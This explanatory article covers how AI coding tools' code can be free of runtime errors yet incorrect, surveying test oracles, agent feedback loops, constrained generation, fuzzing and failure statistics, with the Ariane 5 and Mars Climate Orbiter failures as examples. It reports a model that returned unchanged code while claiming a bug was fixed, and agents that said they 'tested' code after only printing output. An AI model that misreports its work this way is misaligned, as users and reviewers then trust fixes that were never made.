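# Runtime-error-free code and correct code: what AI coding tools guarantee and how to measure it

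## Why a program that never crashes can still be wrong

A program can fail by stopping before it finishes, for example because it divides by zero, reads past the end of a list or runs out of memory. Programmers call this a runtime error, meaning a failure that the running program or the platform beneath it signals. A program can also run to the end and deliver a wrong result without any signal, which is called a silent failure. A program that is free of runtime errors can therefore still be incorrect.

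Whether a program is correct depends on its specification, a statement in ordinary language or logic of what the program must do for which inputs. A program is functionally correct if its behaviour meets the specification for every input the specification covers. Language models, the AI systems behind today's coding tools, now write a large share of new software. When somebody says that such a tool produces "error-free code", they may mean that the code is free of runtime errors or that it is functionally correct, and anyone who wants to test the claim has to settle which one first.

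### How a run can end

Evaluations of language models have borrowed the standard way programming contests classify results. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a study of models on contest problems, the judge first tries to compile each program, that is, to translate it into a form the machine can run. If that fails, the verdict is a compile error. Otherwise the judge runs the program on a set of test inputs, and an abnormal stop counts as a runtime error. If the program finishes, the judge compares its output with a reference output, and any mismatch counts as a wrong answer. A program passes only if its output matches on every test.

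Programs that exceed the time or memory limit get separate verdicts. A timeout is ambiguous, since the program may be stuck in an endless loop or may be correct but slow. The judge also reports only the first failure, so a program that crashes on one test and would give a wrong answer on the next counts only as a crash.

The line between compile errors and runtime errors depends on the programming language. An undeclared variable stops a C or Rust program from compiling, but in an interpreted language such as Python the same mistake surfaces only when the program runs. For this reason, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) excluded interpreted languages from *Unreliable in Practice?*, their study of 86,726 faulty programs. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) instead counts even syntax errors as runtime errors, and syntax and indentation errors make up 46.5% of the crashes it reports.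 Two published runtime-error rates may therefore cover quite different kinds of errors.

*HPC-Bench* (Cui, Lim and colleagues, 2026) counts runtime errors separately from wrong results. It tested whether three 2025 models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder) could speed up the most time-consuming part of 92 scientific and other compute-heavy programs without changing the results. Each model made ten attempts per program, 2,760 in all. In the single-thread setting, 249 attempts did not compile, 50 stopped with a memory error, 268 ran but produced different results from the original program, and 71 left no output that the checker could read. A vendor could truthfully say that fewer than 2% of the attempts ended in a runtime error, even though wrong results were more than five times as common.

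The ratio of runtime errors to wrong answers varies with the task, so one rate does not predict the other. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* attributes 44.1% of failures on NP-complete problems, a class of hard search problems, to runtime errors and 33.2% to wrong answers. On problems with known efficient methods, runtime errors account for 23.2% of failures and wrong answers for 46.6%. The newer models Gemini-3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rarely time out, and their failures are divided between crashes and wrong answers.

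### The mean of a list

Suppose someone asks a coding tool for a function that returns the mean of a list of numbers, and the tool offers three versions. Version A divides the sum by the length. Version B does the same but returns 0 if the list is empty. Version C has an off-by-one error and divides the sum by the length plus one. Whether each version is correct depends on the specification, and the table covers three specifications.

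| | Version A: sum / length | Version B: as A, but 0 for an empty list | Version C: sum / (length + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for [2, 4] | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Result for the empty list | runtime error (division by zero) | 0 | 0 |
| Specification 1: return the mean of every non-empty list | correct | correct | wrong |
| Specification 2: as 1, and return 0 for the empty list | wrong | correct | wrong |
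| Specification 3: as 1, and raise an error for the empty list | correct | wrong | wrong |

Version C never crashes but is wrong under all three specifications, so the absence of runtime errors does not imply correctness. Correctness does not rule out crashes either, since version A returns the right mean for every list that specification 1 covers but crashes on an empty list, which the specification excludes.

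The original request, "return the mean of a list", leaves open what the program should do with an empty list. Arithmetic does not settle this either, because an empty list has no mean, so somebody has to choose. Specification 1 does not deal with this case, and perhaps a better specification would.

Specification 3 is a sensible choice. An exception interrupts a function and passes a signal to the code that called it, which can catch the signal and display "no data" instead of a number. With version B, the calling code receives a 0 and cannot tell an empty list from a list whose mean really is 0. Raising the exception is therefore correct under Specification 3, and an evaluation that counts every exception as a defect would reject the correct program and accept version B. Only an exception that nothing catches should count as a runtime error.

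The table also holds only if numbers can grow without limit, which many languages don't allow. Take version A and the list [2000000000, 2000000000] in Java, with 32-bit integers. The sum exceeds the largest value that 32 bits can hold and wraps round to a negative number, so the function returns −147,483,648 without an error. Rust, in the debug mode that programmers use during development, stops with a runtime error at the same addition, while Python's integers grow as needed and the answer is correct. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) reports this pattern in failed programs from six language models. Rust programs had more overflow crashes, because in C, C++ and Java the same mistake typically produces a wrong answer with no error. A low crash count may therefore reflect the language as much as the quality of the code.

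### Why a wrong result is harder to recognise

When version A crashes on the empty list, the platform prints an error message, so even someone who does not know the function's purpose can see that something went wrong. Version C returns 2 for [2, 4] without any error, and a reader can recognize the fault only by knowing that the function should return the mean, which is 3. The code alone does not show that this is a fault, because the same formula would be correct if the request had been for an average that includes one extra zero, which statisticians use to pull the averages of very short lists toward zero.

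A test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed output is right, such as an expected value worked out by hand, a trusted reference program or a human judge. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of obtaining one the test oracle problem. Crash detection avoids most of this problem because it is what they class as an implicit oracle, one that needs neither a specification nor knowledge of the subject and works for nearly all programs. This is why fuzzing, which runs a program on many random inputs, finds crashes so easily. They add that crashing can be acceptable or desired behaviour in some systems. Pastore, Mariani and Fraser observe in *CrowdOracles* that, beyond generic properties such as not crashing, every oracle needs some form of human input.

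Barr and colleagues also define soundness and completeness for oracles. A sound oracle never accepts wrong behaviour (a false pass), and a complete oracle never rejects right behaviour (a false fail). In general, no oracle can be both. For the mean function, an oracle that checks only for crashes is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts version C on every list and, under specification 3, rejects version A for doing what the specification requires.

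Partial oracles help when nobody can supply every expected value. For example, adding 10 to each number in a list should raise the mean by exactly 10. Version C gives 2 for [2, 4] and about 8.67 for [12, 14], an increase of only about 6.67, so the test exposes the fault without anyone working out the correct means. Barr and colleagues call a test built on such a relation a metamorphic test. Testing whether the mean stays the same when the list is reordered would miss this fault.

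When a language model writes the oracle as well as the program, the oracle may repeat the program's faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) recounts two studies by Konstantinou and colleagues, which found that oracles from language models tended to record what the code did rather than what it should do. When the models wrote tests from faulty code, the share of faults that the tests caught fell from 25% to about 14%. A model that reads version C may well write a test that requires the mean of [2, 4] to be 2. A review of 83 studies, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), found that 38 reported oracles too weak to catch the faults they should, while 11 reported oracles so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. The number of studies that report a problem may not match how often it occurs, but these counts suggest that errors in such evaluations are more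 often false passes than false failures.

### Correct, and still not free of bugs

Suppose an oracle is perfect and version B meets specification 2 on every input. A hospital uses it to display average temperatures, and a patient with no readings appears at 0 degrees. The function did what the specification required, but a nurse who needed to know that nobody had taken a temperature would still call it a bug.

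"Bug-free" usually means that a program does what its users need in every situation it encounters. That is a stronger claim than functional correctness, which only requires the program to meet its written specification. Benchmarks often use "functional correctness" to mean something even weaker, that a program passed a particular set of tests. Version C, for example, passes any test whose numbers add up to zero, such as [−1, 1], and fails every other test.

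Even the strongest evidence about software, a mathematical proof that the code meets its formal specification, does not guarantee that the code does everything its users expect. seL4's developers have such a proof for their microkernel, the small core of an operating system. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* answers the question of whether the kernel has zero bugs with "Yes, of course, and no, of course not." The proof rules out every departure from the specification, provided that its assumptions hold. The seL4 project says these include assumptions about the hardware and the code that starts the machine. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, adds that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not cover.

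Programs can also fail because of external problems. *Proof* (2015), a chapter of a textbook on the SPARK programming language, distinguishes logical errors, which come from the programmer's oversight, from external errors, such as a missing file, which can occur however well the program is built. A well-designed program handles external errors, but only if someone thought to require it.

### Ariane 5 and Mars Climate Orbiter

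Two official accident reports from the 1990s show both kinds of failure. Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures how the rocket is pointing and moving. Its software, almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded this limit and the conversion raised an exception. A backup unit with identical software had failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds earlier.

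Engineers had looked for faults of this kind and identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80%. They reasoned that the unprotected values could not grow too large, which was true of this variable on Ariane 4. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

Ariane 5's software did crash, but much of the error lay in its specification. The specification required the unit, on any exception, to report the failure, store a record of it and shut down its processor, and the supplier had followed that instruction. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Nor did the crash stay visible, because the failed unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the nozzles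 to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The error that led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter did not crash any software. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes a ground program that calculated the effect of small thruster firings and wrote the results to a file. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force equals 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of the firings by that factor for months. Every entry was a valid number, and nothing raised an error. The spacecraft was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest, but later reconstruction put the figure at 57 km, below the 80 km that the project considered survivable. NASA lost contact on 23 September 1999.

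Formatting errors had kept the navigators from using the same files for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of receiving correctly formatted files in April, the team saw that the data seemed to understate the firings. They could not find out why, partly because most of the thrust acted at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, and they could not measure it directly in that direction. The spacecraft also computed the velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth. These values could have served as an oracle, but the navigators did not know about them until long after launch. Engineers identified the unit error on 29 September, six days after the loss. NASA (2009) later attributed the failure to verification that never confirmed whether the software met its requirements.

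### What no tool can decide

A tool that could read any program and say, without fail, whether it can crash or whether it is correct would have spared both missions a good deal. Such a tool cannot exist. The reason goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, from which it follows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. Take any program P that raises no errors of its own, and write a function that first runs P and then divides by zero. The function causes a runtime error exactly if P finishes, so a universal crash detector would answer the question that no algorithm can answer. Now replace the division by zero with a correct calculation of the mean. The new function is correct exactly if P finishes, and a universal correctness checker is impossible for the same reason. (The argument assumes unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states,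 but far too many to go through.)

This rules out a method that works for all programs, but a proof may still be possible for an individual program. AdaCore, which develops tools for SPARK, offers a prover that can establish that no input triggers a runtime error in a particular program. The analysis always ends, though it may take a few hours on a large program. The tradeoff is that programmers have to deal with false alarms, and the prover sometimes fails to prove properties that are true and provable, mostly in floating-point arithmetic and in integer operations such as division. For version A, the programmer could state as a condition of use that the list must not be empty, and the prover would then check that condition wherever other code calls the function.

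## What a coding tool checks before it hands over code

A language model writes a program one token (a short piece of text such as a word or a bracket) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the tool draws one and adds it to the text. Training makes working code more likely, but this procedure never runs the program or compares it with a specification, so the model alone guarantees neither freedom from runtime errors nor functional correctness. The output may not even compile, because, as *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) points out, the tokens can form any string, including strings that no compiler accepts.

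Unlike a language model, a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the code it translates. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from a software security company, illustrates this with a C function that adds one to an integer. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all translated it into the obvious one-line Python function. The two functions differ on overflow, which C leaves undefined, and none of the models pointed this out. Whether the translation is correct depends on what the C programmer expected to happen on overflow, which the code does not record. In *Position Paper*, Du, Wang and Wang (2025) argue for adding guarantees from outside the model, using type systems, program analysis and formal verification.

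### The agent's loop

A coding agent runs such checkers on the code the model generates and returns any error message to the model, repeating until the checks pass or the budget runs out. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the feedback into compiler messages, results of running the code, human comments and the model's own critique. The table lists the steps in their usual order, though agents often skip or repeat some.

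| Step | What goes in | What a pass establishes | For which inputs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | the request, plus any code and documents the tool has read | nothing | none | everything |
| Parse | the program text | the text follows the language's grammar | all | undeclared names, wrong types, all behaviour |
| Compile or type-check | the text and the libraries it uses | the code obeys the language's static rules, such as never passing text where a function expects a number | all, as far as the rules reach | division by zero, running out of memory, wrong formulas |
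| Lint (search for suspicious patterns) | the text and a list of patterns | the linter found none of the listed patterns | no particular ones | any fault that matches no pattern |
| Run | the program and some inputs | the program finished without an uncaught error | the inputs used, on that machine | other inputs, and whether the output is right |
| Run existing tests | the program and the project's tests | the results match what the project's developers expected | the tested inputs | untested behaviour, often including the new feature |
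| Run self-written tests | the program and the model's own tests | the code agrees with the model's reading of the task | the inputs the model chose | whether that reading is right |
| Review | the change, the request and perhaps the test results | the reviewer found nothing to object to | the cases the reviewer considered | whatever the reviewer missed |

Parsing and type-checking cover every input because they examine only the program's text, but they can enforce only the language's rules. For example, versions A and C of the mean function would both compile if they were written in Rust for whole numbers. Running the program shows what it does, but only on the inputs chosen for the test.

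Two experiments measured how often code that compiles still fails its tests. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues asked seven models to translate C libraries into Rust and to write small Rust programs that use recently changed libraries. On average, 65.9% of the outputs did not compile. With up to 15 or 20 rounds of compiler feedback, depending on the task, the figure fell to 20.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8 on the translation task, feedback cut the share that did not compile from 51.8% to 7.5% and raised the share that passed the unit tests from 32.0% to 61.0%. Almost a third of its final programs therefore compiled but failed at least one test.

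*Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding assistants on Cangjie, a language released in 2024 that is rare in models' training data. Without tools, GPT-5 produced code that compiled for 5.2% of the 248 tasks and passed the tests for 4.8%. When the same model ran inside OpenAI's agent Codex CLI, which could read the documentation and run the compiler, its code compiled for 80.6% of tasks and passed for 66.9%. On the 84 tasks that required a whole class (data and functions that have to work together), the agent's code compiled for 67.9% but passed for only 32.1%. Compiling was therefore a good sign of correctness when GPT-5 worked without tools, probably because its code compiled only on easy tasks, but a poor sign for the agent's larger programs.

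Running a program gives only limited assurance that its code is correct. Trail of Bits describes a user whose copy of Vendetect, a tool that detects copied code, crashed. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself) and submitted a rewrite, which stopped the crash but left the tool's output empty. The actual cause was two files whose names differed only in upper and lower case, which the user's file system could not distinguish. The reviewer, who had written the original function, at first found Claude's explanation plausible. But the new version failed the project's unit tests, so running them before review would have exposed the fault.

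Existing tests mostly check that old behaviour still works. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) manually compared model-written and human-written versions of 212 changes to open-source projects and found that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. In some cases the model returned the old code unchanged, which would pass every test it had passed before. One of these responses confidently claimed that the bug was fixed.

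### Ruling out errors while the model writes

A tool can also check each token before adding it to the program, which is called constrained generation. Let *L* be the set of valid programs and *s* the text so far. The tool accepts a token *t* only if *s* followed by *t* can be continued with some text *s′* to form a program in *L*. Otherwise it sets the probability of *t* to zero and draws again. If generation finishes, the program is therefore in *L*.

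The guarantee depends on *L*. In the simplest version, *L* contains every text that follows the language's grammar, but this removes few errors. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) studied six open models writing TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. They found that about 6% of the compile errors were grammar errors and the other 94% were type errors. The researchers therefore built a checker that also tracks types. Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects text. A grammar check would allow `, 10)` next. The type check rejects that and accepts `.toString()`, which turns the number into text.

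Type constraints cut compile errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less. When the models wrote code from a description, it rose by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The constraints can help only with programs that would not have compiled, and most of that model's failed programs compiled but gave wrong results.

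Even this gain depends on how the constraint is applied. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and regenerated only the others. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker to every program from the start, and Qwen2.5 32B then passed 72.3% of the HumanEval tasks, compared with 82.3% without constraints. The checker supports only part of TypeScript, so it blocks some valid programs. In one task, the natural solution calls a function `isPalindrome` that is defined later in the file. The checker does not allow such calls, so after the letters `is` the model continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for something else, and produced a program that satisfied the type rules but was wrong.

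Biagiola and colleagues also tested a complete grammar, one that blocks no valid text, for the configuration format TOML. The share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, and stayed at 62.5% for Qwen3-Coder-Next, the strongest of the three. When the grammar forbade a single optional space before the equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. So constrained generation helps weak models most, and a small omission in the grammar can sharply lower a strong model's score. *AGDecode* (2026) notes that grammar constraints do not enforce requirements about context or meaning.

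The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which rules out models available only through a provider's interface. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues avoided this requirement for Rust. Their tool completes an unfinished program with placeholders so that the ordinary compiler can check it. If the compiler reports an error, the model receives the message and starts again. The average share of outputs that did not compile fell further, from 20.7% to 13.1%. For Opus 4.8 on the translation task, it fell to 2.6%, but only 62.3% of the programs passed their tests, barely more than with ordinary feedback.

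### When the model writes its own tests

Suppose a user asks for "the mean of a list" and needs an error for the empty list, as in specification 3. The model writes version B, which returns 0 for the empty list, and adds a test that expects 0. The test passes because it is based on the same misreading of the request as the code. Writing the test first would not help if the model made the same mistake both times.

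Tests can also copy a fault from the code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models from 2025 write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs and for their repaired versions. When the models were given the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests required the faulty behaviour and 2.98% caught the bug. When they were given the repaired code, 0.46% required the faulty behaviour and 8.51% caught the bug. Most of the remaining tests passed on both versions, so they did not reveal the bug. The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from repaired code also wrote the most tests requiring the faulty behaviour from faulty code, so using a more capable model may not solve the problem.

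Many tools make this worse by accepting a generated test only if it passes on the current code. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) warns that this rule can discard the tests that expose a defect. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measured the effect by planting faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), using only faults that the project's own tests missed. Between 8% and 17% of the generated tests passed only on the faulty code, while 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. The researchers could count the tests that revealed faults only because they kept failing tests, which ordinary tools would have discarded. Of the tests that passed only on the faulty code, 83% to 91% still enforced the fault after several later changes to the project. When a developer repairs such a fault, the test fails, which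 makes the repair look like a mistake.

Writing its own tests may do little to help an agent finish its task. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 agent runs on 500 real issues from Python projects in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because those models differ in many other ways, changing the instructions for a single model gives better evidence. Asking four models to write more or fewer tests changed the number of solved issues by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One possible reason is that the test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. An agent that reports it "tested the code" may only have looked at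 some output.

Hiding the code from the model when it writes tests helps somewhat. Zhao and colleagues had the model describe what the faulty method was meant to do, then write tests from that description alone. The share of bug-catching tests rose from 2.98% to 4.50%, and the share of misguided tests fell from 3.84% to 2.69%. Giving the model both the description and the code helped very little.

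Model-written tests still miss most faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), they caught at most about 30%, even though the models had inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour. A failing test doesn't prove that the code is wrong either. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only 56% to 59% of the tests from plain prompts passed, and the test itself was often at fault. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human. Evaluators should therefore never use a tool's own tests to decide whether its code is correct.

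### What the providers promise

In their 2025 terms, OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub did not promise correct output. OpenAI warned that output may be inaccurate and required users to evaluate it before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. It offered the service "as is", without a warranty that it would be accurate or free of errors. Anthropic's commercial terms also disclaimed warranties and left customers to judge whether an output suited their purpose. GitHub's terms for its coding assistant Copilot made users responsible for their own code, including any suggestions they accepted, and its documentation told them to review and test suggestions.

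All three companies offered business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of certain legal claims by others. It applied, with conditions, to claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property such as copyright. It did not cover defects, so if accepted code miscalculates a customer's invoices, the business that used the code bears the loss. Providers often revise these terms, and large customers can negotiate their own, so a buyer should read the contract in force.

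### A claim that can be tested

Since neither the model nor the contract says what "error-free" means, the evaluator has to. A testable version of the claim has this form:

> On at least [share] of [tasks], [tool, version and settings] delivers code that [property] on [inputs], according to [oracle]. It does so [on the first attempt, or after at most *k* repairs with feedback from named checks]. This assumes [language, platform and limits].

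Each claim about a tool's code should cover either the absence of runtime errors or functional correctness, not both. The oracle that judges the code must not come from the tool under test, and the tool should not have access to the final tests while it repairs its code. The share of tasks that succeed should be calculated over every task the tool received. Otherwise a tool could improve its score by delivering nothing for hard tasks.

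The number of attempts can change the pass rate more than the choice of model. On the 164 function-level tasks of Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 with a short guide to Cangjie's syntax passed 64.0% in one attempt. With ten attempts, at least one program passed for 96.3% of the tasks. A vendor could advertise either number, but the second is useful only to a customer who already has tests that can identify a correct program.

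For a tool that writes data-processing functions, the vague claim might become two precise ones. Both would cover 300 requests the tool had not seen before, with at most five automatic repairs and no human help. Each function would run on 1,000 permitted inputs in a stated version of Python with 2 GB of memory. The first claim is that at least 99% of the functions raise no uncaught exception on any of these inputs. The second is that at least 95% return the same result as an independently written reference program on all of them. A single failing input refutes a vendor's claim of "no errors on any input", but passing tests can establish it only if they cover every permitted input. That is impractical for most programs, so the vendor would need a proof.

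## Measuring runtime errors and proving their absence

To find out whether at least 99% of a tool's functions raise no uncaught exception, an evaluator has to run the functions and count those that raise one. Published studies differ in several choices that affect this count, so the same programs can have quite different runtime-error rates in two evaluations.

### Counting runtime errors

The evaluator first lists the events that count as runtime errors. In Python these are mostly uncaught exceptions, and in Rust they are panics, which are controlled stops after a failed operation. In C they are signals the operating system uses to kill a program, such as a segmentation fault after an illegal memory access. The evaluator also has to decide how to count borderline cases such as exhausted memory, which contest judges count separately. *Idea First, Code Later* counts a refusal or an unfinished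 program as a compile error or a runtime error, so refusals could raise a model's runtime-error rate.

Test inputs should resemble those the program will receive in use. The specification must also permit them, since a crash on a forbidden input doesn't violate it. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems in Rust, uses a verifier to prove that each input generator can produce only inputs that satisfy the problem's conditions. Some generators target inputs likely to cause errors, such as boundary values and numbers that might overflow. *PROBE*, the benchmark by Nogueira and colleagues, is less strict. For 255 of its 1,651 problems, a language model generated additional inputs, and the researchers did not require edge cases, partly because some of the relevant inputs were too long for a model to write out. Very large inputs are also the most likely to exhaust memory, so the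 benchmark may miss some crashes.

Each run also needs a clean environment, because a file left behind by one program can cause or prevent a crash in the next. Cheng and colleagues fixed the versions of the compiler, the standard library and the test runner, and ran every program in a fresh container, an isolated copy of that system. For each program they recorded whether it compiled and passed, which error messages it produced and how long it took. The environment also includes time and memory limits. PROBE's time limit is three times what the slowest human-written solution needed on its slowest test.

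Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on its first test, crashes on the second and passes the third. *Idea First, Code Later* keeps the first failure, so it would record a wrong answer. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) keeps the worst result and ranks runtime errors above wrong answers, so it would record a runtime error. PROBE would count a third of the program under each outcome. An evaluator can avoid this inconsistency by recording the outcome of each run and calculating the summaries afterwards.

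Two summaries are useful. The rate per program is the share of programs that hit at least one runtime error. The rate per execution is the share of runs that end in one, which PROBE averages first over the programs for a problem and then over the problems:

> rate(*o*) = (1/*P*) Σₚ (1/*N*) Σₙ *t*ₚₙ(*o*) / *T*ₚ

Here *P* is the number of problems, *N* the number of programs per problem, *T*ₚ the number of tests for problem *p*, and *t*ₚₙ(*o*) the number of runs of program *n* that ended in outcome *o*.

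GPT-4.1-mini wrote 8,255 Java programs for PROBE, five per problem. Of these, 345 (4.2%) crashed on at least one test, but only about 3% of the test runs ended in a crash. The gap can be much larger. If 10% of programs each crash on one input in a thousand, only 0.01% of runs fail. The share of programs that crash is the more relevant figure for someone who adopts a single program and runs it every day for years.

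### Fuzzing and sanitizers

Many crashes occur only on inputs stranger than a tester would think of, and fuzzing generates such inputs automatically. A fuzzer takes a few valid inputs and changes them at random, for example by flipping bits, deleting a section or replacing a number with the largest value its type can hold. It then runs the program on each variant, often thousands of times a second. A coverage-guided fuzzer also tracks which parts of the code each input reaches. If a variant reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. The resulting inputs can pass a series of checks that purely random data would almost never get through.

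A fuzzer detects only failures that produce a signal, and many memory faults in C and C++ produce none. One Rust program in PROBE tried to write to column *n* of a table whose columns ran from 0 to *n* − 1, and Rust stopped the program. In C, the same mistake might overwrite a neighbouring value without stopping the program.

Sanitizers are compiler options that expose such faults by adding checks to a program. AddressSanitizer, for example, places forbidden zones around each block of memory and keeps a map of the addresses that the program may use. Before every read or write, the program checks the map and stops with a report if the address is forbidden. AddressSanitizer also delays the reuse of released memory so that it can catch code that still uses it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports arithmetic faults such as signed integer overflow. These checks can halve a program's speed, so developers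 mostly use them in testing.

Turning on sanitizers can raise the measured runtime-error rate without any change to the code, so evaluators should report which sanitizers they used. This matters most when they compare languages, because Rust and Java have some of these checks built in.

A crash found by fuzzing is a defect only if the specification permits the input that caused it, so someone has to check the input behind each crash. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) built new tests for PROBE problems because inputs from fuzzing may violate a problem's constraints. Fuzzing also doesn't measure how often a program will fail in use, because fuzzers are designed to find unusual inputs. Estimating that rate requires inputs drawn at random from realistic use.

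### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the evaluator draws inputs in this way and sees no failure in *n* runs. The true failure rate *p* may still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small

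Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1% (0.99% without the approximation). If the true failure rate were higher than that, 300 clean runs would happen less than one time in twenty. An evaluator would need three million clean runs to support a claim of at most one failure in a million.

A test of 300 functions is just large enough to establish the claim about 99% of functions, provided none of them fails. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the tool's functions would fail. If one of the 300 fails, the observed rate is only 0.33%, but the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, so the test no longer establishes the claim. To allow for one failure, the evaluator would need to test about 470 functions.

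For a claim about functions, *n* is the number of functions, and a function is clean only if all of its runs are. If each of the 300 functions runs on 1,000 inputs, *n* is still 300. Dividing three by the 300,000 runs would not show that at most 0.001% of the functions are faulty, because runs of the same function tend to succeed or fail together. Similarly, 300 answers to one request provide little evidence about other requests.

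The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. A function that adds 32-bit numbers may run without error on 300 lists of people's ages but overflow on a list of national populations.

### How often model-written programs crash

In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira and colleagues analysed 86,726 failed programs that seven models wrote in C++, Java, C and Rust for PROBE's problems. Of these, 52,669 did not compile, and the other 34,057 had a runtime error on at least one test. Rust had the most of both, with 23,416 compile failures and 11,038 programs with runtime errors. Java had the fewest compile failures (6,996), and C++ had the fewest programs with runtime errors (5,605).

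The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the failures by cause. Two experts labelled a sample of 300 runtime errors, and the model's labels matched theirs in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language. The table covers the first attempts with the standard prompt, 57,785 programs per language.

| | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a runtime error | 2.8% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
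| *Share of these runtime errors:* | | | | |
| Access outside an array or other structure | 60.0% | 45.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Number too large for its type | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 44.0% |
| Out of memory | 10.7% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% |
| Wrong assumption about the input format | 4.3% | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
| Runaway recursion | 8.0% | 14.3% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Much of the difference comes from which errors each language detects. Rust has a large share of overflows because its debug mode checks for them. By default, Rust omits these checks in release builds, so the same code would show fewer runtime errors and more wrong answers. Languages also differ in how they handle input errors. The usual input functions in C and C++ skip spaces and empty lines, so a program written for the wrong input format may read the wrong values and keep running. Java and Rust parse input more strictly, so the same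 mistake stops the program.

When a program failed, the model received the error message and could try again up to twice. For each common type of runtime error, fewer than one in ten of the programs ended up passing every test, about two thirds still crashed or no longer compiled, and between 20% and 34% ran to the end but gave wrong results. Feedback therefore turned a crash into a wrong answer at least twice as often as into a correct program. Both would count as improvements if only the runtime-error rate were reported.

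The feedback may explain part of this. After a crash, the model received the error message, but after a wrong answer it was told only that the program had failed the tests. An agent that can inspect intermediate values has more information. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference to crashes. The number of Java programs with runtime errors went from 4,051 to 4,090.

All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and most are small. Of the Java programs Qwen2.5 14B wrote, 11.2% crashed on at least one test, compared with 1.6% of those by gpt-oss-120b, the newest and largest open model in the study. Current models do much better still. In *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 solved 97.5% of the Rust problems in one attempt, whereas GPT-4.1-mini passed 67% of the Rust test runs in PROBE. The two problem sets differ, and the selection for *VeriContest* favoured easier problems, but the gap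 is too large to treat the older rates as those of a current tool.

### Wrong answers beside the crashes

Nogueira and colleagues excluded wrong outputs from their analysis because judging them requires knowing what each program was meant to do. The benchmark they used does record wrong outputs, since it compares every result with an expected one.

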